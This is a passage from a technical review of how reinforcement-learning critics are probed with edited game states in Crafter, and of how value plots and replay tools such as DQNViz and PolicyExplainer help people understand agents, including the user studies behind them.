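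The network has no memory, so something in its current observation must indicate that most of the rewards are gone. As the game goes on, the inventory fills up, the agent moves from grassland into caves, night falls, and food and water run down. Any of these changes could lower the value estimate, and the curve alone cannot show which one does. Naderi and colleagues suspected the inventory.

### Stating the order in advance

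Their method has four steps:

1. Select states from recorded episodes by a fixed rule, such as the last state before the agent first collects a diamond.
2. Make edited copies of each state that differ only in the features under test.
3. Use the rules of the game to decide which copy should have the highest value. This is the expected ordering.
4. Pass all the copies through the frozen critic and count how often its estimates follow that order.

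If the expected ordering of the $m$ copies runs from lowest to highest, the success rate over $N$ states is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat V(s_1) < \hat V(s_2) < \dots < \hat V(s_m)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Some of their tests require only that one copy has the highest value, whatever the order of the rest.

The prediction can fail, and every state that meets the selection rule counts toward the result, unlike when matching a curve to screenshots. Editing one observation is enough to run the test because the network has no memory.

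The success rate measures only the order of the estimates, not their accuracy or the size of the differences between them.

### The diamond and the pickaxe

The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. But a visible diamond often comes shortly before a reward, so a critic could learn to raise its estimate whenever a diamond is on the screen. To find out whether the critic's estimate reflects the need for a pickaxe, Naderi and colleagues made four versions of each state, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. They expected the version with both to have the highest value.

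The table shows how three imaginary critics would respond. All three start from an estimate of 0.2 with neither object:

- Critic A adds 0.5 for a diamond and subtracts 0.1 for a pickaxe, as a sign that fewer rewards remain.
- Critic B adds 0.5 for a diamond and 0.1 for a pickaxe.
- Critic C subtracts 0.1 for a pickaxe, and adds 0.9 for a diamond only if the agent has a pickaxe.

| Version | What the agent can do | A | B | C |
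|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and pickaxe | Collect the diamond at once | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Diamond only | Make a pickaxe first | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Pickaxe only | Search for a diamond | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Neither | Make a pickaxe and search | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Passes the test | | No | Yes | Yes |

Critic B passes even though a diamond adds the same amount whether or not the agent can collect it. A stricter measure is how much more the diamond adds when the agent has a pickaxe:

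$$\big[\hat V(\text{both}) - \hat V(\text{pickaxe only})\big] - \big[\hat V(\text{diamond only}) - \hat V(\text{neither})\big]$$

This measure is 0 for A and B and 0.9 for C. The actual critic is probably more like C than B, because Naderi and colleagues found in other tests that adding tools usually lowered its estimates. If a pickaxe lowers the estimate without a diamond and raises it with one, the measure must be positive. Reporting the measure's average would settle whether the critic is more like C.

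They took the last state before the agent first collected a diamond in each of the 3,504 episodes where it did so. They left out 21 states in which the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe. They removed the diamond by replacing every visible diamond with stone. The version with both objects had the highest estimate in 3,330 of the remaining 3,483 states (95.61%).

### Results of the six tests

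The chance levels in the last column are rough calculations for a critic whose estimates are unrelated to the edits:

| Expected ordering | Sample | Success rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late inventory lowers the value of both an early and a late observation | 10,000 pairs | 89.06% | 25–50% |
| Diamond with iron pickaxe is the highest of four | 3,483 states | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe is the highest of four | 6,567 states | 87.67% | 25% |
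| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 states | 99.31% | 50% |
| Visible water adds most when health and water are low | 9,473 states | 82.25% | 23% |
| A visible cow adds most when health and food are low | 9,692 states | 83.24% | 23% |

To pass the inventory test, two comparisons must both be correct. The probability of passing by chance is 25% if the comparisons are unrelated and approaches 50% if the same swap usually moves both estimates in the same direction. In the water and cow tests, a particular one of four differences must be the largest and also positive, so the probability of passing by chance is slightly below 25%.

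All the results are far above chance, but a critic that had learned only simple associations would also score far above chance. The plant test is the clearest example, because a ripe plant in front of the agent usually comes just before a reward. A critic could pass by responding to that one tile, without having learned any rule about what makes a plant edible. The plant edit is the cleanest of the six, since it changes a single tile between two forms that both occur in the game.

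The average difference between the ripe and unripe versions was 0.652. Eating the plant for the first time earns 1, but an unripe plant can still ripen later, so the correct difference could well be below 1. It depends on how soon the plant would ripen and whether the agent would come back for it.

#### Food and water

For the water test, Naderi and colleagues chose states five steps before the agent drank and in which water was visible. They set health to 2 or 9 and the agent's water level to 0 or 9, and either left the visible water in place or replaced it with grass. This gives eight versions of each state. For each combination of health $h$ and water level $r$, they calculated how much the visible water added:

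$$\Delta(h, r) = \hat V(h, r, \text{water}) - \hat V(h, r, \text{no water})$$

They expected this to be largest when health was 2 and the water level was 0. For food, they did the same with the food level and visible cows.

Separate comparisons show that the critic's estimate depends on thirst more reliably than on health. With health at 2, visible water added more to a thirsty agent's value than to a fully hydrated one's in 98.47% of states. With the water level at 0, visible water added more at low health than at full health in only 85.63% of states. The cow test gave a similar pattern.

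#### Iron and stone

The iron test has the same form as the diamond test but a lower success rate. Naderi and colleagues had to exclude 3,281 states in which the agent could have made another stone pickaxe, a third of the total. (Their conclusion states the rule for coal instead of iron, but in the original game's code, published by Hafner (2021), a wood pickaxe is enough for coal.)

They also describe a case where the expected order fails. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, but the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. They attribute this to the critic's estimate falling as the inventory fills. Stone is also so common that seeing some adds little to the agent's prospects. The critic may still have learned that collecting stone requires a pickaxe, but this case shows that its response to tools can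 outweigh that rule.

#### What the samples leave out

The diamond, iron and plant states all come from just before the agent collected or ate the item. They test whether the critic distinguishes a reward one step away, but they provide little evidence about how it values a diamond on the far side of the screen with lava in between.

In these three tests, only the version expected to have the highest value was unedited. If the critic tended to give unfamiliar states lower estimates, it would pass more often for that reason alone. Replacing a diamond with stone produces an ordinary scene, but a late inventory that lacks only the iron pickaxe may be rare. As a control, researchers could start from states where the agent faces a diamond without a pickaxe and give it one, so that the edited state should have the higher value. The water and cow tests are less open to this objection because the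 condition expected to have the highest value usually requires editing too.

The replacement tiles also change what can happen in the game. Naderi and colleagues point out that the agent can mine stone. Replacing a lake with grass lets the agent walk there and zombies appear there. Repeating each test with a different replacement tile would show how much the results depend on the choice of tile.

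The confidence intervals are narrow (94.92% to 96.27% at the 95% level for the diamond test), but they account only for the choice of episodes. Naderi and colleagues ran every state through the same network, trained with a single random seed, so the results don't show whether another training run would produce a critic with the same responses.

They ran the tests on earlier checkpoints of the same agent. Success rates were noisy before the agent first collected the item and rose once it began to succeed, so the orderings probably don't come from the network's design or the form of the input.

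### Tools as a sign of rewards already collected

To test the inventory explanation, Naderi and colleagues took two observations from each episode, one a fifth of the way through and the other four-fifths of the way through (around steps 126 and 504 in an episode of median length). They swapped the 12 inventory entries between the two observations and left everything else unchanged, including health and terrain. In 8,906 of 10,000 episodes, the estimate for both observations was lower with the late inventory than with the early one. In 100 of the remaining episodes, the swap had no effect because the two inventories were identical.

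The result is strong evidence that the inventory itself affects the estimate, and that caves, darkness and hunger aren't the only reasons the estimate falls over the game. It doesn't show how much of the fall the inventory explains. Suppose the estimate is 6 for the early state and 0.2 for the late one, and giving the early state the late inventory lowers its estimate to 1. The inventory would then account for 5 of the 5.8 points. The success rate would be the same if the inventory accounted for only 0.1 points.

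Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned that the world contains a finite amount of reward. But it may have learned only that having an iron pickaxe means less reward remains. During training, an agent with an iron pickaxe had always completed at least nine achievements already: collecting wood, stone, coal and iron, placing a table and a furnace, and making three pickaxes. A critic without memory would probably use the pickaxe as a reliable sign that those rewards are gone.

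But the pickaxe does not use up the rewards. If a player started a new game with an iron pickaxe, all 22 achievements would still be available and several would be easier to complete. A good player's prospects would improve, yet this critic's estimate would probably fall. The estimate responds to the pickaxe, which accompanies the loss of future reward but does not cause it.

The lower estimate might still be right for this particular agent. The actor receives the same inventory and might not make a second pickaxe, so it could miss a reward that is still available. Researchers could test this by loading the edited state into the game and letting the agent play on, as Witty and colleagues did in Amidar.

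### Why the agent enters lava

Of the 10,000 episodes, 69.0% ended when the agent stepped into lava. The share was 78.0% in episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% in the rest. In the states immediately before, Naderi and colleagues found that:

- 71.84% had a negative value estimate
- 99.2% had food, water or energy at 2 or below
- 57.2% had full health.

They describe states with negative estimates as "depressed" and the agent's deaths in lava as suicide, and compare the agent to people who have lost their sense of meaning. None of the measurements concern feelings. A negative estimate means the network predicts that the agent will lose more discounted reward than it gains, and the rewards explain the behaviour more simply.

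According to Naderi and colleagues, stepping into lava in Craftax-Classic ends the episode without a penalty, while starving gives a reward of −0.1 for each health point lost. If the value estimate is −0.05 and the agent enters lava, the reward and the value afterwards are both 0. The temporal-difference error is +0.05, so PPO makes the action more likely.

The incentive is larger when food or water has run out. In Hafner's code, an agent without one of them loses a health point every 16 steps while awake, so it dies after 144 steps if it starts with full health and finds nothing. The table compares this with entering lava at once, using γ = 0.99:

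| Rules | Lava at once | Slow death |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic, as Naderi and colleagues describe it | 0 | −0.44 |
| Original Crafter | −0.90 | −0.44 |
| Craftax-Classic with a penalty of 2 for dying | −2.00 | −0.92 |

In the original Crafter, stepping into lava sets health to zero, and the agent loses 0.1 reward for every point of health it had left. The two games may therefore reward opposite choices, and an agent trained in the original might not behave this way. Matthews and colleagues do not list lava among the differences between their version and the original. However, the documentation of EnvPool, a library of game environments, lists lava and death as separate ways for an episode to end in Craftax-Classic, which fits the description by Naderi and colleagues.

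The percentages are weaker evidence than the incentive. Estimates stay near zero for most of the later game, so many may be slightly negative even when the agent is nowhere near lava. Food and water also run low as an episode goes on. The 71.84% figure is hard to interpret without the share of negative estimates in other late states. Some of the deaths could be accidents, because the agent searches for diamonds in the mountains, where there is lava. That might also explain why lava deaths were more common in episodes with a diamond.

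If the agent were certain to enter lava on its next step, the correct estimate would be zero. A negative estimate at that point suggests either an error or a policy that only sometimes enters lava and does badly when it doesn't.

When Naderi and colleagues trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped ending episodes this way and collected diamonds and ate ripe plants more often. This shows that the behaviour depends on the rewards, but not whether the deaths were deliberate or accidental, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid both. A more direct test would be to take states beside lava, raise food and water to 9, and see whether the actor becomes less likely to step in.

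Part of the improvement in diamonds and plants may instead come from a difference in learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. The new agent's learning rate fell to zero over 10 billion steps. The original agent's fell over 100 billion, so it had dropped by only a tenth when Naderi and colleagues saved the version they tested. Matthews and colleagues found that scores in a harder version of the game rose faster near the end of training, whether training lasted 1 billion or 10 billion steps, and attributed this to the learning rate. A fair comparison would give both agents the same learning-rate schedule.

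### Does the critic contain a world model?

Naderi and colleagues argue that the critic has formed an implicit world model. They define a world model as something that takes in past inputs and predicts the future, which requires learning how the environment works. The critic's model is implicit because they trained the critic only to estimate returns.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of model, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. A critic that responds to some of the game's rules could qualify under a definition that broad. Saying that the critic has a world model is more informative if we also state which predictions someone could obtain from it.

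Systems with an explicit world model make those predictions directly. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the model starts from a real situation and generates a sequence of imagined states, each with a reward and a signal for whether the episode continues. The actor and critic learn from these sequences. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) adds a world model to PPO as a separate network, trained to predict the next observation from the action and what came before. Researchers can check either model by comparing its predictions with what happens next.

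The Crafter critic outputs one number. If one state leads to a diamond in ten steps and another leads to a first ripe plant in ten steps, and the rewards are otherwise the same, a correct critic gives both states the same value. You therefore can't tell from the value which will happen. The critic also doesn't take an action as input, so it cannot predict how moving left would differ from moving right. Its hidden layers may contain more information than its output does, but the expected orderings test only the output.

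The diamond result shows that the estimate depends on a combination of objects that determines whether a reward is available, rather than on diamonds alone. The water result shows that it also depends on how much the agent needs a resource. A network can learn such combinations from rewards alone, without predicting any future state. The recorded episodes averaged 944 steps, so 10 billion training steps would be about 10 million episodes. Even if the agent collected a diamond in only 15% of them, the critic would have received well over a million examples of a diamond and an iron pickaxe followed by a reward.

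*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which can in principle be recovered from its policy. This result does not support the stronger claim, because the Crafter agent has one fixed reward scheme and cannot be given other goals. The proof also concerns policies, whereas Naderi and colleagues tested a critic.

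Researchers could test for predictions more directly by training a small network to work out the next observation from the critic's hidden activity and the agent's action. They would need to compare its accuracy with that of the same network given only the current observation, since most of the screen stays the same from one step to the next. The most useful targets would be changes that don't affect reward, such as the path that appears where the agent has mined a block, because a critic is unlikely to represent them unless it has learned how the game works.

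## Replay tools: what people learn from value plots

Most published value curves come with an interpretation by the researchers who made them. Replay tools let other people interpret the values themselves. They link a recorded game to the agent's outputs, so a user can scrub through an episode, compare the Q-values of the available actions, or jump to a moment where the values diverge. The edits in CoinRun and Crafter tested what the critics respond to, but finding out whether a display helps people understand an agent requires tests on people.

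### Three tools

The CoinRun interface let researchers move along a value curve and go straight to the frames with extreme advantage estimates. Its developers chose and explained the failures they used to demonstrate it.

*DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) presented a tool for deep Q-networks that play Breakout. Its main display covers 25,000 steps of play and marks the agent's actions and rewards. A user can search it for a pattern, such as the paddle moving right and then left at least five times in a row, and play the matching video.

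The developers used such patterns to find moments when the agent was stuck in a loop. They then wrote a program that made random moves when it detected repetition, instead of at a fixed rate. Wang, Gou and colleagues report that, over ten runs of 25,000 steps, the agent averaged 4,899 points and 503 random moves. With random moves at a fixed rate of 2%, it made almost as many (492) but averaged only 3,781 points. These results are good evidence that the patterns mattered for play, but they don't show whether other users would have found the patterns or interpreted them correctly.

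PolicyExplainer, which Mishra, Soni and colleagues presented in *Why?* in 2022, displays values more directly. It lists states in order of how much the choice of action matters, each with a box coloured by the state's value. The user drags a selection bar along the list, and a second panel shows the selected states with one rectangle per action, coloured by Q-value. Clicking a state shows the path the agent would take from there to its goal.

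In one demonstration, a robot that can carry two boxes passes the second box without picking it up. Its Q-value for picking up the box is slightly lower than for moving on. The Q-values don't explain this preference, so the user drags from one action to the other, and the tool displays rules from a decision tree, a separate model trained to copy the agent's choices. According to these rules, the robot picks up a box only when it isn't already carrying one.

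Mishra and colleagues tested PolicyExplainer on ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning. Each student completed nine trials with PolicyExplainer and nine with a tool that gave its explanations as text. The task was to understand explanations of a simulated taxi's actions.

The students rated PolicyExplainer higher than the text tool for understanding and trust, and said it took less mental effort. For understanding and effort, its worst rating was better than the text tool's best. Some students gave up on the text explanations, but in the trials they completed, they interpreted both kinds of explanation correctly. The researchers did not ask them to predict what the taxi would do in new situations.

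The study also can't show how much the values contributed, because PolicyExplainer combined them with rules, diagrams and paths. However, four students said they found the Q-values intuitive. Three HIV researchers who tried the tool on a drug-recommendation task found it easy to use, though one suggested replacing the Q-values with confidence values.

### Picking moments by the value gap

An episode can last thousands of steps, so some tools select a few moments for the user to watch. A common measure of a state's importance is the gap between its best and worst actions:

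$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018, uses Q-values in this spirit to summarise an agent's behaviour through the states with the most effect on future reward. PolicyExplainer subtracts the average Q-value instead of the lowest. The two measures can rank states differently, as in this invented example with three actions:

| State | Left | Wait | Right | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
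|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lava on the right | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Only one safe move | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Both measures leave out the corridor. The first rates the other two states as equally important, while the second ranks the state with only one safe move higher.

A constant bias changes neither measure, but errors that differ between actions can distort both. Suppose the network has not learned that the lava is fatal and gives "right" a value of 4.9. The gap in that state falls from 5.0 to 0.2, the same as in the corridor, so the summary leaves the state out. A user looking for faults would therefore miss the state where the agent is most likely to make a fatal mistake.

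Errors in the Q-values can also make an unimportant state look important. In the earlier example of four equally good actions with noisy estimates, the average gap between the highest and lowest estimates would be about 2.1. A program that picks the largest gaps from thousands of states will favour states with the largest errors. The lowest Q-value is often especially unreliable, because an agent that usually takes its top-rated action has little experience of the one it rates lowest.

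Even when the value estimates are correct, the selected moments are unusual by design. They show the agent in situations where a mistake would badly hurt its result, so a user who sees only these may get a poor idea of how it normally plays.

### Ranking whole episodes

Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, extended the value gap from single states to whole episodes, which they call trajectories. They multiplied the gap at each step by a second term and averaged the results over the episode. The version that worked best used the state's value relative to the value of the final state:

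$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|} \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \big[\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')\big] \times \left|\frac{V(s)}{V(s_{\text{final}})}\right|$$

Here $\tau$ is the episode and $|\tau|$ is its number of steps. If a state has a gap of 4 and a value of 6, and the episode's final state has a value of 10, the first state contributes 4 × 0.6, or 2.4.

The researchers collected episodes throughout the training of PPO agents, so they had both good and bad play. They then ranked the episodes by each measure and examined the top five. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a jointed arm up to a target height in as few steps as possible. In LunarLander, it has to land a spacecraft within 1,000 steps.

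| Measure | Acrobot: average steps | LunarLander: average reward | LunarLander: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap alone | 70.0 | 117 | 1,000 |
| Gap × how far the chosen action beats the average | 70.0 | 188 | 433 |
| Gap × relative value | 68.8 | 207 | 319 |

In LunarLander, selecting episodes by the gap alone turned up ones that ran out of time. A craft that keeps hovering may spend many steps in states where one wrong action would badly hurt its score, which would give it a high average gap even if it never lands. The gap measures how much the choice of action matters, so it is a poor guide to how well the agent is playing.

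The researchers also checked the top episode by replaying it. At each step they forced the agent to take a different action, then let it continue as usual. With the relative-value measure, every change in Acrobot made the episode longer, while some changes made it shorter with the gap alone. This check is useful because it relies on what happened in the game rather than on the estimates.

The ranking still depends on those estimates, and the extra term, "goal proximity", does not always measure closeness to the goal. An Acrobot agent receives a reward of -1 on nearly every step, so correct values are most negative at the start, and the ratio would be largest far from the goal. Anyone who wants only the most successful episodes could sort them by reward without using value estimates. Clifford F and colleagues did not test whether people understood the agents better after watching the selected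 episodes.

### Liking, predicting and finding faults

A user may like a value plot without predicting the agent's behaviour any better, and a user who can predict its next move may still not notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers therefore need to measure these outcomes separately, but many papers measure none of them. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

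Their own study tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They trained four deep Q-networks to play Ms. Pacman, each with different rewards:

- 1 for each dot eaten
- 1 for each energy pill or ghost eaten
- 0.5 for each step survived
- −0.5 for each step survived, so that the best strategy is to lose a life quickly.

The study had 100 participants, recruited online. Each question showed them a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and they chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would give 25% correct. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how easy each explanation made it to identify the goal and how well it helped them understand that goal.

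| Explanation | Correct | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards for each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The predicted rewards, shown as text and a figure, had the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy. Participants rated the description of the next action much higher, although their accuracy with it was close to chance. Had the researchers collected only ratings, they would have ranked these two explanations in the wrong order.

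With predicted rewards, participants were right only slightly more often when they felt confident (36.9% of the time) than when they felt neutral (32.6%).

Most of the advantage of predicted rewards came from one agent. Participants were right 50.5% of the time for the agent that was trying to lose a life, but only about 30% of the time on average for the other three. Towers and colleagues point out that this agent was the only one with negative rewards, so the minus sign was enough to identify it. A correct forecast for the agent rewarded for surviving would also stand out, because it would show 0.5 on every step. But participants could use that clue only if they knew how each goal was rewarded.

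This is closer to fault detection than a preference rating is, because a player who saw an agent trying to lose would consider it faulty. But many faults would not produce such an obvious sign. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, its critic's estimate rose at the end wall, so a user would have seen a high predicted reward and no warning.

The display also described only one moment of the game, dividing the predicted reward among 40 future steps. A value curve would instead show how the prediction changes after each event, though not how often the agent expects rewards. The 34.9% figure therefore doesn't measure how well people would do with a curve.

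*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared how well 124 participants, divided among four treatments, understood an agent in a simple strategy game. One of the explanations used bars to show the future reward that the agent predicted, separated by type. A value curve adds those types together, so any benefit from the bars could come from information that the curve leaves out.

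### Testing the curve itself

Neither Mishra and colleagues nor Towers and colleagues compared the same replay with and without a value curve. That comparison would isolate what the curve adds, provided both groups of participants watched the same episodes for the same length of time. Otherwise, the extra panel might help simply by making people look longer.

The questions would depend on what researchers want to measure. To measure how well people predict the agent's behavior, researchers could pause the game and ask what the agent will do next. To measure how well people detect faults, they could train one agent normally and another with a known fault, then ask which is faulty. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) considers a harder choice, in which someone needs to rank several agents because the best one may be too expensive to use.

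Such a study would need many more people than the PolicyExplainer test. Suppose participants pick the faulty agent from a pair 50% of the time without the curve and 60% of the time with it. Researchers would need almost 400 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ten answers from one person provide less information than ten answers from different people, since someone who misreads the curve once will probably do so again.

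If the critic is accurate in every episode, the study can't show whether people trust a curve that is wrong. To test whether the curve makes users overconfident, the study could include episodes like those in which KataGo rated its winning chances above 99% and then lost.

### A signal for people who teach robots

The displays described so far are for trained agents, but *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) proposed one for agents that are still learning. People who teach a robot often assume it is learning nothing while it keeps failing, although its value estimates may be changing in ways that will later improve its behaviour. The researchers found this belief in a set of 816 statements from people who had watched learning agents.

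Their signal, called Insight, is the average size of the temporal-difference error over the last $N$ steps:

$$\text{Insight}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\delta_{t-i}|$$

The signal averages the size of the error over five steps, so that an observer has time to notice each change. It ignores the sign of the error because good and bad surprises both change the estimates. If a step produces an error of 0.5 or −0.5 and its neighbours produce none, the signal is 0.1 for the next five steps.

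Hilpert and colleagues tested the signal in a simulation. A cleaning robot moved around a 64-cell grid. It earned 0.5 for each of two patches of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. They ran 300 episodes with each of five random seeds.

Early in training, the signal rose after rewards and penalties. Later, its peak moved from the exit towards the start as value spread backwards in Jueng's grid. Large peaks appeared during the first 2,400 steps, before the robot began to collect rewards noticeably more often. The signal also continued after the robot's behaviour had settled, so its estimates were still changing.

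Vases produced the highest average signal, which the researchers compare to trauma, though they warn against taking the word literally. The learning rate is a simpler explanation. Each visit corrected a tenth of the error, so, ignoring later rewards, the error would shrink from 1 to 0.9 after one broken vase and to 0.35 after ten. The robot soon learned to avoid vases, so it rarely broke enough of them to make the error small.

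The signal can be high even when the agent is learning nothing useful. If a reward depended on a coin toss, the signal would keep rising after each toss even if the estimate were exactly right, and a teacher might wait for progress that was impossible. The simulation did not test this case because the rewards in the cleaning task were fixed.

No teachers saw the signal in the study. Hilpert and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether people understand the signal and teach differently because of it. They also warn that a display resembling an emotion could lead users to overestimate a robot's abilities.
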